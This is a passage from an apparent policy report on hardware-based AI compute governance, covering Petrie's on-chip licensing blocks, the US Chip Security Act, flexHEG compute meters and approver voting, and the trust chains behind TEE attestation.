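Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes moving the licence check out of the firmware. The design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block performs a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right, but only while the block has an allowance.

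The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a 128-bit random number, called a nonce, which the owner forwards to the regulator. The regulator signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. Since the licence is valid for only one nonce, the owner can't use it twice.

The manufacturer builds the regulators' public keys into the physical layout of each block, so a firmware update can't change them. The main type of block holds no secret that an attacker could extract, because the private keys stay with the regulators.

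A circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates at roughly four transistors each, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100, and would take up about 0.5% of the chip's area.

An attacker who wants to use a finished chip without permission would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where a defender has to stop every attack and an attacker needs only one success. The design is mainly meant to stop a secret project with a billion dollars to spend and no state backing. Petrie calls defence against a state a more ambitious goal, because a state may take part in designing and making the chips.

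Because the keys are fixed, nobody can remove a regulator's public key from chips already in use if a thief copies the matching private key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage, and keeping backups of the private keys in several places, because losing them all would permanently disable the chips. If a state left the agreement, its key would likewise remain in every chip made before then.

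Regulators could avoid some of this by putting one public key in the circuit and dividing the private key among themselves. They could then give shares to new members without changing the chips, although former members would have to delete theirs. They would also need to be sure that nobody kept a complete copy of the private key when it was created.

### What the chip maker could still do

Petrie acknowledges that outsiders can trust the blocks only after a detailed investigation of their design, their manufacture and the way the keys get into them.

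A designer could leave a route through the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that every route for data or computation passes through several blocks. The factory might still build something different, so Petrie also proposes that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished chips and photograph the circuits. The photographs would reveal an added or missing circuit, but they might not reveal the chemical sabotage that led Cankaya to give up on a jointly trusted chip, because such sabotage leaves the layout unchanged.

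Someone altering a finished chip would have to get past each of its ten thousand blocks, but someone who can alter the design they share may have to make only one change. Petrie recommends using several different block designs in each chip, mainly so that one flaw doesn't compromise all the blocks. This would also make sabotage by a designer harder if separate companies supplied the designs.

However, some of Petrie's alternative blocks would make collusion easier. These blocks rely on a secret shared with the regulator, in case someone breaks public-key cryptography, perhaps with a quantum computer. A trusted facility programs the secret into the chip. An employee there could keep a copy and use it to write licences for those blocks, and a quorum of regulators couldn't prevent it. If such blocks were a minority, a thief with all their secrets would still have to defeat the other blocks.

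The nonces could also leak the owner's data. Because they look random, a dishonest chip maker could hide data in them and a dishonest regulator could read it. Petrie mentions an output of about 10 kilobytes as a possible concern for data centres without outside connections. With 10,000 blocks, each chip's nonces would total 160 kilobytes per request. If 10,000 such chips requested licences twice a day, they would send out 3.2 gigabytes daily, enough to leak a terabyte of model weights in about ten months.

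Another of Petrie's alternative blocks would largely solve this. It combines a fixed block number with a count of the licences used, so the owner could predict every nonce and stop any that looked wrong.

### When one operator holds two roles

Suppose each licence needs signatures from two of three regulators, and one operator controls both the chip maker and one of the regulators. With Petrie's firmware design, this operator can ignore the other two regulators by changing the firmware. If the keys are in the circuit instead, the operator still needs a second regulator's signature for any chip already made to the agreed design.

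It may still be able to stop those chips. Nonces and licences travel in and out of the blocks through ordinary parts of the chip, and Petrie suggests that a small on-chip processor could manage the traffic. If the chip maker's firmware runs that processor, an update could stop delivering licences to the blocks. Owners could refuse the update if they knew what it did. Building the keys into the circuit therefore protects better against forged permission than against a wrongful shutdown.

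A government is in this position, even without owning a chip maker, if the law lets it order the company to sign a particular firmware release or if the company would lose too much by refusing.

Suppose the chip maker is independent but two of the three regulators belong to one government, such as the US Departments of Commerce and Energy. One president could direct both. The third regulator would have no influence, as in the earlier quorum example, and neither of Petrie's designs would help, because both signatures would be genuine.

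Expiring licences also make it easier to shut down chips than to approve their use. Chips stop once too few regulators renew their licences, so nobody has to sign a shutdown order. Under a two-thirds rule with nine regulators, six must agree to a licence, so any four can block it. A government that controlled four of the nine could switch off everyone's chips, though it couldn't license its own developers without help. An agreement between states would therefore work better if it allotted signatures by government rather than by agency.

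### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, opposes any built-in means of disabling them. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it calls "hard-coded, single-point controls" always a bad idea. It argues that they would give hackers a target, damage trust in American technology and create a permanent flaw that the user can't control. Its chips also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so a failure could do harm outside AI.

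Nvidia cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It let the government read users' messages by holding copies of the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the existence of a government backdoor undermined users' confidence.

Requiring a quorum partly meets this objection, because a thief with one of nine licensing keys could neither license a chip nor stop one. But in Petrie's firmware design, the chip maker's signing key would still be a single point of failure. This weakness already exists, since someone who stole Nvidia's signing key could presumably disable any chip whose owner installed the thief's firmware. Licensing would give thieves and governments more reason to want the key.

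Petrie's 2025 design does not depend on that key, but it fits Nvidia's description of a permanent flaw more closely. If a mistake made the blocks reject genuine licences, no update could repair them. Petrie concedes that flaws could block legitimate use, and expects chip makers to avoid them with the methods they already use for other standard circuits.

The Clipper comparison is less convincing, because a licence gives the regulator no access to the owner's data unless someone has rigged the nonces. Nvidia also objects to remote disablement "without user knowledge and consent", but the owner of a licensed chip would know when its permission expires. The owner's consent would mean little, though, because the only alternative would be a chip that doesn't work. Lawmakers could exempt scanners and radar by limiting the requirement to data-centre chips.

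Trust in American technology depends on who the regulators are. Foreign customers might accept chips that need a licence to keep running if their own government were one of the signatories, but they would have little reason to if all three signatures came from US regulators.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has so far preferred tracking chips to licensing them. The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the House in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from diverting exported AI chips to China. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records that a committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill by November.

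In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to put the Act in the final defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, so the Act was not law. Eastland's sources said the Act had changed little in the negotiations.

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Act from June, gives most of the duties to the Department of Commerce:

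| Department of Commerce | Companies |
|---|---|
| Assess possible security measures and report to Congress within 210 days | Protect exported AI data-centre chips with a measure that the department accepts |
| Propose rules within 270 days and issue final ones within a year | Supply information for the department's records on request |
| Report on possible improvements after two years, then annually for three more | Report chips that may have gone astray, if the final rules require it |

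The department could also check where exported chips are and keep a register of their locations and users. It could waive the requirements if they put too heavy a burden on American companies' competitiveness and conflicted with national security, but would have to give Congress 30 days' notice.

The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the Act as requiring chip makers to track their chips and report suspected diversion. The June text instead requires the department to write rules, leaves the reporting duty optional, and allows several kinds of evidence. Inspectors could count the chips on site, or a company with headquarters in the United States could periodically confirm that it still has them all. A chip could also exchange signals with a trusted server at a known location, since the signal delay limits how far the chip can be from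 the server.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill's March version would require ten more government employees and cost $12 million through 2031. The office expects companies' costs to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats a mandate as expensive. That comparison covers the duty to supply information but not the cost of the security measures, because the office treats conditions for obtaining an export licence as voluntary.

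The Act wouldn't introduce offline licensing. Huizenga's text says nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or a geofence that disables chips outside a permitted area. It doesn't call for hardware changes to verify location either. Chips inside the United States are exempt, so the register wouldn't help a regulator check training runs in American data centres.

The Act also does little to separate the parties. The Department of Commerce would write the rules, decide on export licences and keep the register. It would have to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, but none would have to sign anything, and all four answer to the same president. An American cloud company could vouch for its own chips abroad, and the department would need its own inspections or location signals to check the claim.

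Nvidia's position on tracking changed during 2026. In March, an industry group it belongs to called the proposed measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia had privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

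TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers can use the results to show US export officials which chips they have and where. Nvidia therefore keeps the record, and it has a conflict of interest much like the one Petrie saw in licensing. If it reports that chips have gone missing, it may lose a customer and draw attention to its own sales checks. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites itself after delivery. Nvidia hasn't said when the software requirement takes effect or exactly how it will verify locations.

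## Compute meters in sealed chips, with rules changed by vote

An operating licence limits how long a chip runs, and location tracking shows where it is, but neither measures how much computing went into a particular model. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a proposed security system for AI chips, could measure this. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* for ARIA, a British government research funding agency. David Dalrymple, a member of the group, came up with the original concept.

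Rival states may never agree on an inspector they would all trust with their secrets, so FlexHEG is meant to replace the inspector with a device next to each AI chip. The device would examine the chip's work and report only a conclusion, such as that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP. States would still have to trust the people who design and build the device, vouch for the data that enters the cluster, and change the rules.

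### A processor inside a sealed enclosure

The device, called a guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can monitor the data and instructions passing in both directions. It can also encrypt outgoing data and sign statements about the chip's work. A sealed enclosure protects both the chip and the processor from the owner.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical volume of the same project, recommend making the processor an interlock, their term for a component on a path that the chip's data has to take. They prefer to put it in the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because other manufacturers can already supply replacement controllers. The processor could also repeat random parts of the chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 processing units in an Nvidia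 Blackwell chip, which would let it check about half a percent of the work.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs of damage that an inspector can find later, which deters owners who want to hide their cheating. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects a break-in and erases the secret keys or destroys the chip, for instance by discharging capacitors through it. Rules need a tamper-responsive enclosure if they must hold even against a state that openly abandons a treaty. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they can't estimate the cost per device.

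Sealing chips also makes repairs difficult. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 chips, stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected stops. Technicians who open the enclosures for repairs could tamper with them. Owners could instead put spare chips in each enclosure and leave it closed, but they would have to pay for the spares.

Different companies could make the processor and the enclosure, so that neither has to be trusted with both. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers and using the majority result if they differ. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the volume on international security, describes a version for two rival blocs. Each bloc supplies one processor, and the device locks if their outputs don't match. Countries outside both blocs could rely on it "as long as they trust the blocs not to collude",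 a rare explicit statement of the non-collusion assumption. However, either bloc could stop the chips by building a processor that deliberately gives mismatched outputs.

### Counting operations across a cluster

Thousands of chips contribute to one model, so a count for each chip isn't enough. The interlocks have to work out which chips' operations could have influenced the result. Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock can count its own chip's operations, for example from the chip's performance counters or the code it runs. The interlocks then build a shared record, the FLOP log, in four steps:

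1. Each chip switches off for long enough to lose any stored data, then restarts.
2. Its interlock creates a new session number and sets the count for that session to zero.
3. When the interlock sends data to another chip, it puts its entire log in front of the data. The log lists every session that contributed, with a separate count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions missing from its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

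Separate counts are necessary because data travels back and forth between chips. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back.

| Event | Single running total | Separate counts |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 more | 3,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
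| A receives B's result | 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000, so 3,000 in total |

With a single total, chip A adds B's 3,000 to its own 2,000, because nothing in the total shows that it already includes A's earlier work. With separate counts, A can identify its own entry and add only B's 1,000. If A then performs 500 more operations, B's log won't include them until A sends more data. This is correct, because work that A hasn't sent can't have influenced B's results.

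Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log for a million chips would be around 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. A chip may keep calculating while it sends data, so the count in the log it sent at the start could be too low by the end. The interlock therefore adds an allowance in advance and stops the transmission if the chip exceeds it. These allowances don't build up as data moves around the cluster, because the receiving interlocks keep the highest count instead of adding the counts.

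When the model leaves the cluster, the interlock can attach a signed copy of the log to its weights. The log stays with the weights from one run to the next, so a developer can't easily present one long run as several short ones. The developer also can't claim that most of a data centre was serving users if those chips were sending data to the training run.

The count may miss work that produces nothing useful. If a chip spends a day generating practice answers and sends none of them because they are all wrong, that day's work leaves no entry in the model's log. Compute accounting could include this work, and Petrie and colleagues describe a version that uses the chips' signed records instead of the owner's declarations.

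### The auditor who vouches for outside data

Training data has to come from outside the cluster, and the interlock can't measure how much computing went into it. A developer could hide a partly trained model in the data and continue training it with a fresh log. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering, and one of their remedies involves an outside auditor.

The interlock hashes the incoming data and records the hash and the amount of data in the FLOP log. The auditor inspects the same data, perhaps by reading random samples and checking their sources, and signs the hash if people appear to have produced the data. Anyone who later examines the log can check that each hash has a matching signature. Small amounts of data could enter unexplained, but the log would record them, so they couldn't add up to a large amount unnoticed.

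A dishonest auditor's signature could hide most of the computing used to train a model, even if every meter counted correctly and no one else made a false statement. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP. A developer uses 0.9 × 10^26 to train a model, removes the weights from the cluster and discards their log. The auditor signs the hash of the weights, falsely certifying that the file is a collection of human writing. A second cluster loads the file, starts counting from zero and trains the model for another 0.9 × 10^26. The final log shows only half of the computing that went into the model. After ten such rounds, the true total would be 9 × 10^26, but the log would still show 0.9 × 10^26.

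An honest auditor would have a good chance of finding model weights hidden in a dataset. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or about 3.3% of a 60-terabyte dataset, so an auditor who read 100 random passages would have about a 97% chance of hitting at least one piece of it. Text written by another AI model is harder to spot because it can look like human writing. Training on such text can pass on some of the other model's abilities, but if the auditor mistakes it for human work, the log omits the computing used to produce it.

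If the developer owns the auditor, the log is still reliable within a single run, but it no longer limits the total computing behind a model. A regulator could require the developer to keep its datasets and have a second auditor inspect some of them. The first auditor couldn't substitute a harmless dataset, because the substitute's hash wouldn't match the one in the log. However, the second auditor would be another party that could leak the developer's data.

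### A waiting period in place of an inspection

Petrie and Aarne also describe a check that doesn't require anyone to judge the data. The interlock accepts outside data only with proof that its hash existed a certain time ago. An auditor could confirm having seen the hash, or the developer could publish it on a public blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. A developer can't calculate the hash of a trained model before training it, so it has to wait every time it moves a model out of the cluster and back in.

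Suppose chips stop a training run at 10^26 FLOP and outside data has to be three months old. According to Petrie and Aarne, a developer could still reach 10^27 FLOP by joining runs together, but would need ten restarts and at least 30 months. Ten runs have only nine waits between them, however, so the minimum is 27 months plus the time spent training.

A much shorter delay may be enough to stop developers from secretly combining clusters that run at the same time. Chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, so a delay of even a few seconds could make this impractical. The interlock could impose the delay itself if it had enough memory to hold the incoming data.

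With the waiting period, a colluding auditor would have to backdate a hash instead of misdescribing a dataset, and publishing hashes on a blockchain prevents backdating too. But the waiting period also stops honest developers from training on large amounts of recent data, such as this month's news or conversations with users, unless an auditor vouches for it.

### How a chip accepts new rules

Developers will find ways around any fixed set of rules, and AI methods will change, so the guarantee processor has to accept new software, but only from authorised signers. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for a k-of-n check. The processor hashes the update and goes through the attached signatures one at a time. It skips signers who aren't on its list or have already been counted, and checks each remaining signature against the signer's public key. Once it has k valid signatures, it accepts the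 update.

The program counts distinct names on the list, but it can't detect whether any of them share an operator. Someone has to investigate that before the list goes into the chip.

An update can also change the list of signers or the number of signatures required. Under a simple k-of-n rule, a group that reaches k once could remove everyone else and make all later decisions alone. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different updates. Replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while adjusting a number within a permitted range might need fewer signatures. The highest threshold would suit changes to the list of signers.

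Under Dalrymple's original concept, the chips themselves would have rejected any rule update that required them to report to an authority, so owners would not have had to reveal their identities or their chips' locations. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions couldn't do this. Engineers would need a language precise enough to define ideas such as "backdoor", and the bottom layer of software would have to work perfectly from the start because nobody could update it. The chips also couldn't detect malicious intent, and inspectors checking for tampering would need to know where the chips were.

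### States as approvers

For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie propose that a small group of major states or blocs act as approvers. Smaller states could share one approver's seat. All the approvers must sign any change to the rules, so each has a veto. Each version of the rules expires, perhaps after three months, and a chip without a current version locks, so owners can't keep running old rules indefinitely.

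With these two provisions alone, one state could refuse to sign anything until the others met its demands, while every chip moved closer to locking. To prevent this, a majority of approvers can extend the existing rules but not change them. If there are only three approvers, however, two colluding states could extend the rules without the third's consent.

If two of the three states refuse to sign an extension, they can make demands of the third, which can't extend the rules alone. Their own chips would lock too unless they had found a way around the mechanism, so the threat is most dangerous from states that have already broken the rules. The two could also publicly agree to a stricter version, then secretly extend the old one for their own data centres. The third state would follow the new rules without knowing that the others weren't.

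A different majority requirement would make one kind of collusion harder and the other easier:

| Signatures needed for an extension, out of three | States needed to extend old rules secretly | States needed to prevent an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical defences against secret extensions. Chips could prove which version they are running, although a state could claim that some had been lost in transit and use those for forbidden work. Each approver's signing key could be kept inside a guarantee processor that numbered every signature and would not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of this to further research.

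A state that discovered how to bypass the rules on its own chips could also veto the repair by refusing to sign it. The other states might be unable to change their own chips, so they would remain bound by rules that no longer restricted that state.

The approvers' public keys go into each processor during assembly, so a corrupt factory could install its own keys and bypass the vote. Aarne and Petrie want a separate organisation to test the processors, with batches assigned to testing sites at random. Inspectors would then examine about one finished device in a thousand more thoroughly. If 1,000 devices were sabotaged, they would have a 63% chance of selecting at least one, but if only 100 were, the chance would be less than 10%. Yet a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model.

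### When states vote together

States could vote by supermajority instead of giving each approver a veto, and important states could have more votes. The risk is that several states act together. Suppose a change needs 10 of 15 votes. If one large state has four votes and its two allies have three each, those three states can pass a change even if the other countries cast all five remaining votes against it.

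Passing a change takes ten of the 15 votes, so blocking one takes six. None of the three allies can block a change alone. Together they have ten votes, so they can pass any change and block any proposal from the other five countries. If an ally with three votes leaves, the other two can no longer pass a change by themselves, but they can still block one with their seven votes. Aarne and Petrie give the number needed to block as n − k, which would be five here, but five votes against would still leave the ten needed to pass the change.

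A bloc that controlled the vote could write rules that look neutral but mainly affect one country, such as by slowing a type of chip that only that country's companies use. It might do so over an unrelated political dispute, or to make a leading country share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto, which is why Aarne and Petrie concentrate on that version. They acknowledge that vetoes would slow agreement on new rules, and that the state most willing to accept risks could block restrictions that all the others wanted.

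Splitting a country's votes among several independent representatives would help only if they were free to disagree, but Aarne and Petrie expect governments to make their representatives vote together.

One possible protection is a basic set of permissions that no vote can remove. Chips whose rules had expired could still perform small jobs or run models that the approvers had already accepted. A hostile majority could then prevent a country from training frontier models but couldn't shut down all of its computing. This would be hard to build, and nobody could repair a flaw in the permanent permissions without the owners' cooperation.

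### Whether states would stay in the agreement

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to ask when a state would break the agreement. Two rival states each value cooperation at 1. Winning an AI race is worth U to either of them, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the race has a probability c of ending in catastrophe, and the first state to break the agreement otherwise wins with probability p, cooperation is worth more as long as

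U × (1 − c) × p < 1

With U at 1.5 and c at 10%, the first state to cheat would need more than a 74% chance of winning. If U is 2, the figure drops to about 56%, so the result depends heavily on how much a government values victory.

This affects whether chips should enforce the rules or only report violations. If they only report, a state that detects cheating can immediately stop following the rules too, which limits the cheat's advantage. If the chips enforce the rules, the honest state may still be locked into them while its rival moves ahead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, if it kept the risks low while everyone complied. That weakens the case for having chips enforce rules set by vote. The model also has only two players, so it doesn't cover what happens when two of three approvers cooperate against the third.

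### Several signatures for one training run

The approvers could also decide on individual training runs. Petrie and colleagues mention that chips could require permission from several states before a large run begins, and Petrie and Aarne's method for forming a cluster could be adapted to do this. In that method, the developer first declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then requests permission from an outside system and receives a certificate and the public keys of the chips it may communicate with. Without these, the chips can't set up encrypted connections and the run can't start. If several parties had to sign the certificate, the run would need their joint approval.

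A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a US nuclear weapon from being armed without a code, which the people guarding the weapon don't normally have. Joint sign-off would similarly keep whoever holds the chips from using them without permission. The person who releases a nuclear code doesn't need to study the weapon's design, but someone approving a training run may need to know what the developer plans to build.

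The details that would help the signers judge a run, such as its data, size and training method, are also what a competitor would most like to know. The guarantee processors could report only that the plan meets certain conditions, but a computer must be able to test those conditions. For other conditions, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a representative could examine the records in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember. Even a request with no details would reveal that a developer was about to start a large run.

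Joint sign-off is also easier to abuse than a vote on general rules, because the signers may know whose run they are judging. If two of three competing developers had to approve each run, two could agree to approve each other's runs and always refuse the third's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a veto held by states could be useful, since a country behind in AI could use it to negotiate for a slower pace or shared technology. They say a veto on particular training runs is harder to build than one that withholds operating licences.

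### How close the hardware is

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or product exists, and "near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype, while "speculative" ideas have no clear route to one. The ratings for monitoring show how far on-chip meters are behind other sources of evidence:

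| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
| Classifiers that recognise AI training | Currently deployable with cooperative users; near-term against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Monitoring power consumption | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
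| Meters on the chip, including flexHEG | Requires R&D |

Guarantee processors would have to be developed before they could enforce joint sign-off. Petrie and Aarne mentioned a flexHEG prototype in 2025, but it measured power consumption, which is much simpler than controlling a chip's data or counting operations across a cluster.

Ansari compares flexHEG with two other kinds of meter. Petrie's off-switch design uses many small security blocks, which provide redundancy but are exposed across the chip. FlexHEG's single guarantee processor is easier to protect, but if it fails, the whole check fails. The performance counters already in Nvidia's chips are the cheapest option but the easiest to manipulate, because they were designed for finding faults. Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic regulation, where companies are likely to cooperate, and sealed processors where the risk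 of cheating is higher.

Ansari also considers it an open question how much a guarantee processor would slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne partly answer this by estimating how much computing encryption would need. Encrypting the H100's connection to the wider network would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, the faster links between neighbouring chips about 3%, and traffic to the chip's memory about 11%. These rough estimates don't include checking the work.

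Petrie and Aarne had wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They outlined a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million that could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts fitted existing data centres easily. Building the system into new chips would take longer, and they estimated that such chips would replace older ones in frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work. Ansari cites a similar estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers, who expected development to take 18 months to four years and widespread deployment another four.

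## Proof of what a machine ran, and who checks the proof

Guarantee processors have not been built yet, but cloud companies already rent out servers with trusted execution environments (TEEs), which can produce attestations, signed statements of what software they run. A regulator could use these to confirm that a data centre runs an approved program, such as one that logs every training job. Someone has to check the statements, though, and it is often the chip's maker or the machine's owner.

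### From the chip maker's key to the regulator's decision

Suppose a regulator requires a developer to train its models with a program that counts their compute. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how TEEs work in cloud servers. Applied to this example, the process has five steps:

1. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor, and the processor derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.
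2. When the server starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the training program. These hashes are the server's measurements.
3. The processor signs a report of the measurements. The report includes a random number that the regulator has just chosen, so the developer can't reuse an old report.
4. A verification service checks the signature and certificate, and compares the measurements with those of the approved program.
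5. The regulator reads the service's answer and decides whether to accept the training run.

RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, names the roles in this chain. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it in January 2023 as an informational document, so nobody is obliged to follow it.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | Who does it in the example |
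|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip maker |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The publisher of each layer of software |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | The verification service |
| Relying Party | Uses the result to make a decision | The regulator |

In a compute check, the regulator would normally be called the verifier, but in the terms of RFC 9334 it is the Relying Party. In a related draft, *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2024) consider it unrealistic to expect every Relying Party to appraise the evidence, which can be complex. A specialist service therefore usually appraises it.

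RFC 9334 describes two ways for a server's evidence to reach the service that checks it. In the background-check model, the server sends the evidence to the regulator, which forwards it to the service. In the passport model, the server sends the evidence directly to the service and passes only the result to the regulator. The background-check model is safer for a regulator that doubts the service, because the regulator can keep the evidence and ask someone else to check it.

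A measurement is a number, so the regulator also needs to know which program produces it. If the publisher releases the source code and a reproducible build process, anyone can rebuild the program and calculate the expected measurement. One honest person who gets a different number can then expose a substituted program. This doesn't work for the processor's lowest layers of firmware, because their code is secret. Trask and colleagues accept that users have to trust the chip maker for those.

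### Who could produce a false pass

According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud company and a chip maker "would have to collude" to break a TEE's guarantees. This explicitly assumes that the two companies don't collude, but it leaves out the verification service.

A dishonest machine owner needs help from only one other party to fake the proof. The chip maker could certify a signing key that isn't in any chip and use it to sign whatever measurements the owner wants. The verification service could pass evidence that should fail, or the supplier of the expected measurements could list the measurements of a rigged program. Gloria Z (2026) calls the signing keys the hardest part of a TEE to accept in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

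Three commercial services divide these roles differently:

| Service | Who could issue a false pass alone | What a customer can check without the service |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Attestation, which checks machines in Microsoft's own cloud | Microsoft | The processor's signed report, using the chip maker's certificates |
| Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which checks Nvidia's AI chips | Nvidia | The AI chip's signed report, using Nvidia's software, certificates and expected measurements |
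| Intel Trust Authority, which Intel sells as independent of the cloud company | Intel | An Intel processor's signed report, using Intel's certificates |

Microsoft owns the machines that its service checks, so it operates both the Attester and the Verifier. It runs the service inside a TEE on Intel processors and publishes evidence about that TEE. A customer who checks this evidence therefore relies less on Microsoft's word and more on Intel's. But the customer also has to know what the service's software should do, and Microsoft writes that software and owns the machines it runs on.

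Nvidia normally doesn't own the cloud machines it checks, so its verification service gives a customer some protection against the cloud company, but none against Nvidia, which supplies the keys, the firmware, the expected measurements and the result. A customer can run Nvidia's verification software instead of using the service, but still has to rely on Nvidia's certificates.

Intel's service is likewise independent of the cloud company, but when it checks Intel processors, it is not independent of the chip maker. If it checks another company's chip, either that company or Intel could produce a false pass.

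An AI server usually needs at least two of these checks, because its main processor and its AI chips come from different makers. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), for example, uses Intel's tools for the processor and Nvidia's service for the AI chip. Each company checks only its own part, so a pass from Nvidia doesn't show that Intel's pass can be trusted.

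The 5% risk from the earlier quorum example shows how much the choice of service matters. Suppose a cloud company wants to pass off a forbidden program as an approved one, and every other party has an independent 5% chance of agreeing to help. For a single chip, the cloud company's chances are:

| Who checks the evidence | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|
| The cloud company's own service | 100% |
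| One independent service | 9.75% |
| Two independent services, both of which must agree | 5.24% |
| The chip maker's service | 5% |
| The regulator itself | 5% |

In this calculation, using an independent service is riskier than using the chip maker's own. The independent service can't detect a key that the chip maker has falsely certified, so the regulator has to trust both of them not to cheat. The regulator can avoid the added risk by checking the evidence itself or asking a second service, but neither step brings the total risk below the chip maker's 5%.

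Amazon combines even more of the roles in AWS Nitro Enclaves, its version of a TEE. It designs the security hardware, owns the machines and certifies the signing keys, so even a customer who checks every signature independently has to trust Amazon. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype for running AI safety benchmarks on these enclaves. Its protocol would also work with Intel's and AMD's TEEs, which would at least separate the chip maker from the cloud company.

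### Code that two organisations approved

In 2024, OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic tested whether two organisations could use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to run a computation on data that each keeps secret from the other. An evaluator wants to hide its test questions from the developer, which might train a model on them, and the developer wants to hide its model weights from the evaluator.

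*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. Each organisation stored its asset on its own servers, with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions and submitted it with rules about its inputs, its running conditions and who would receive the results. The institute and Anthropic each reviewed the code and the rules, and both had to approve and sign all the code before it could run. Neither saw the other's data.

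The two organisations then sent the real assets through encrypted connections to a TEE with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The TEE ran the model on the test questions, sent the results only to the researcher who had started the job, and shut down. Microsoft's and Nvidia's services checked the attestations. Under RFC 9334, these services were Verifiers, and the institute and Anthropic were the Relying Parties, although the account calls the services "relying parties".

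The stand-in model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the stand-in questions were five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. Writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

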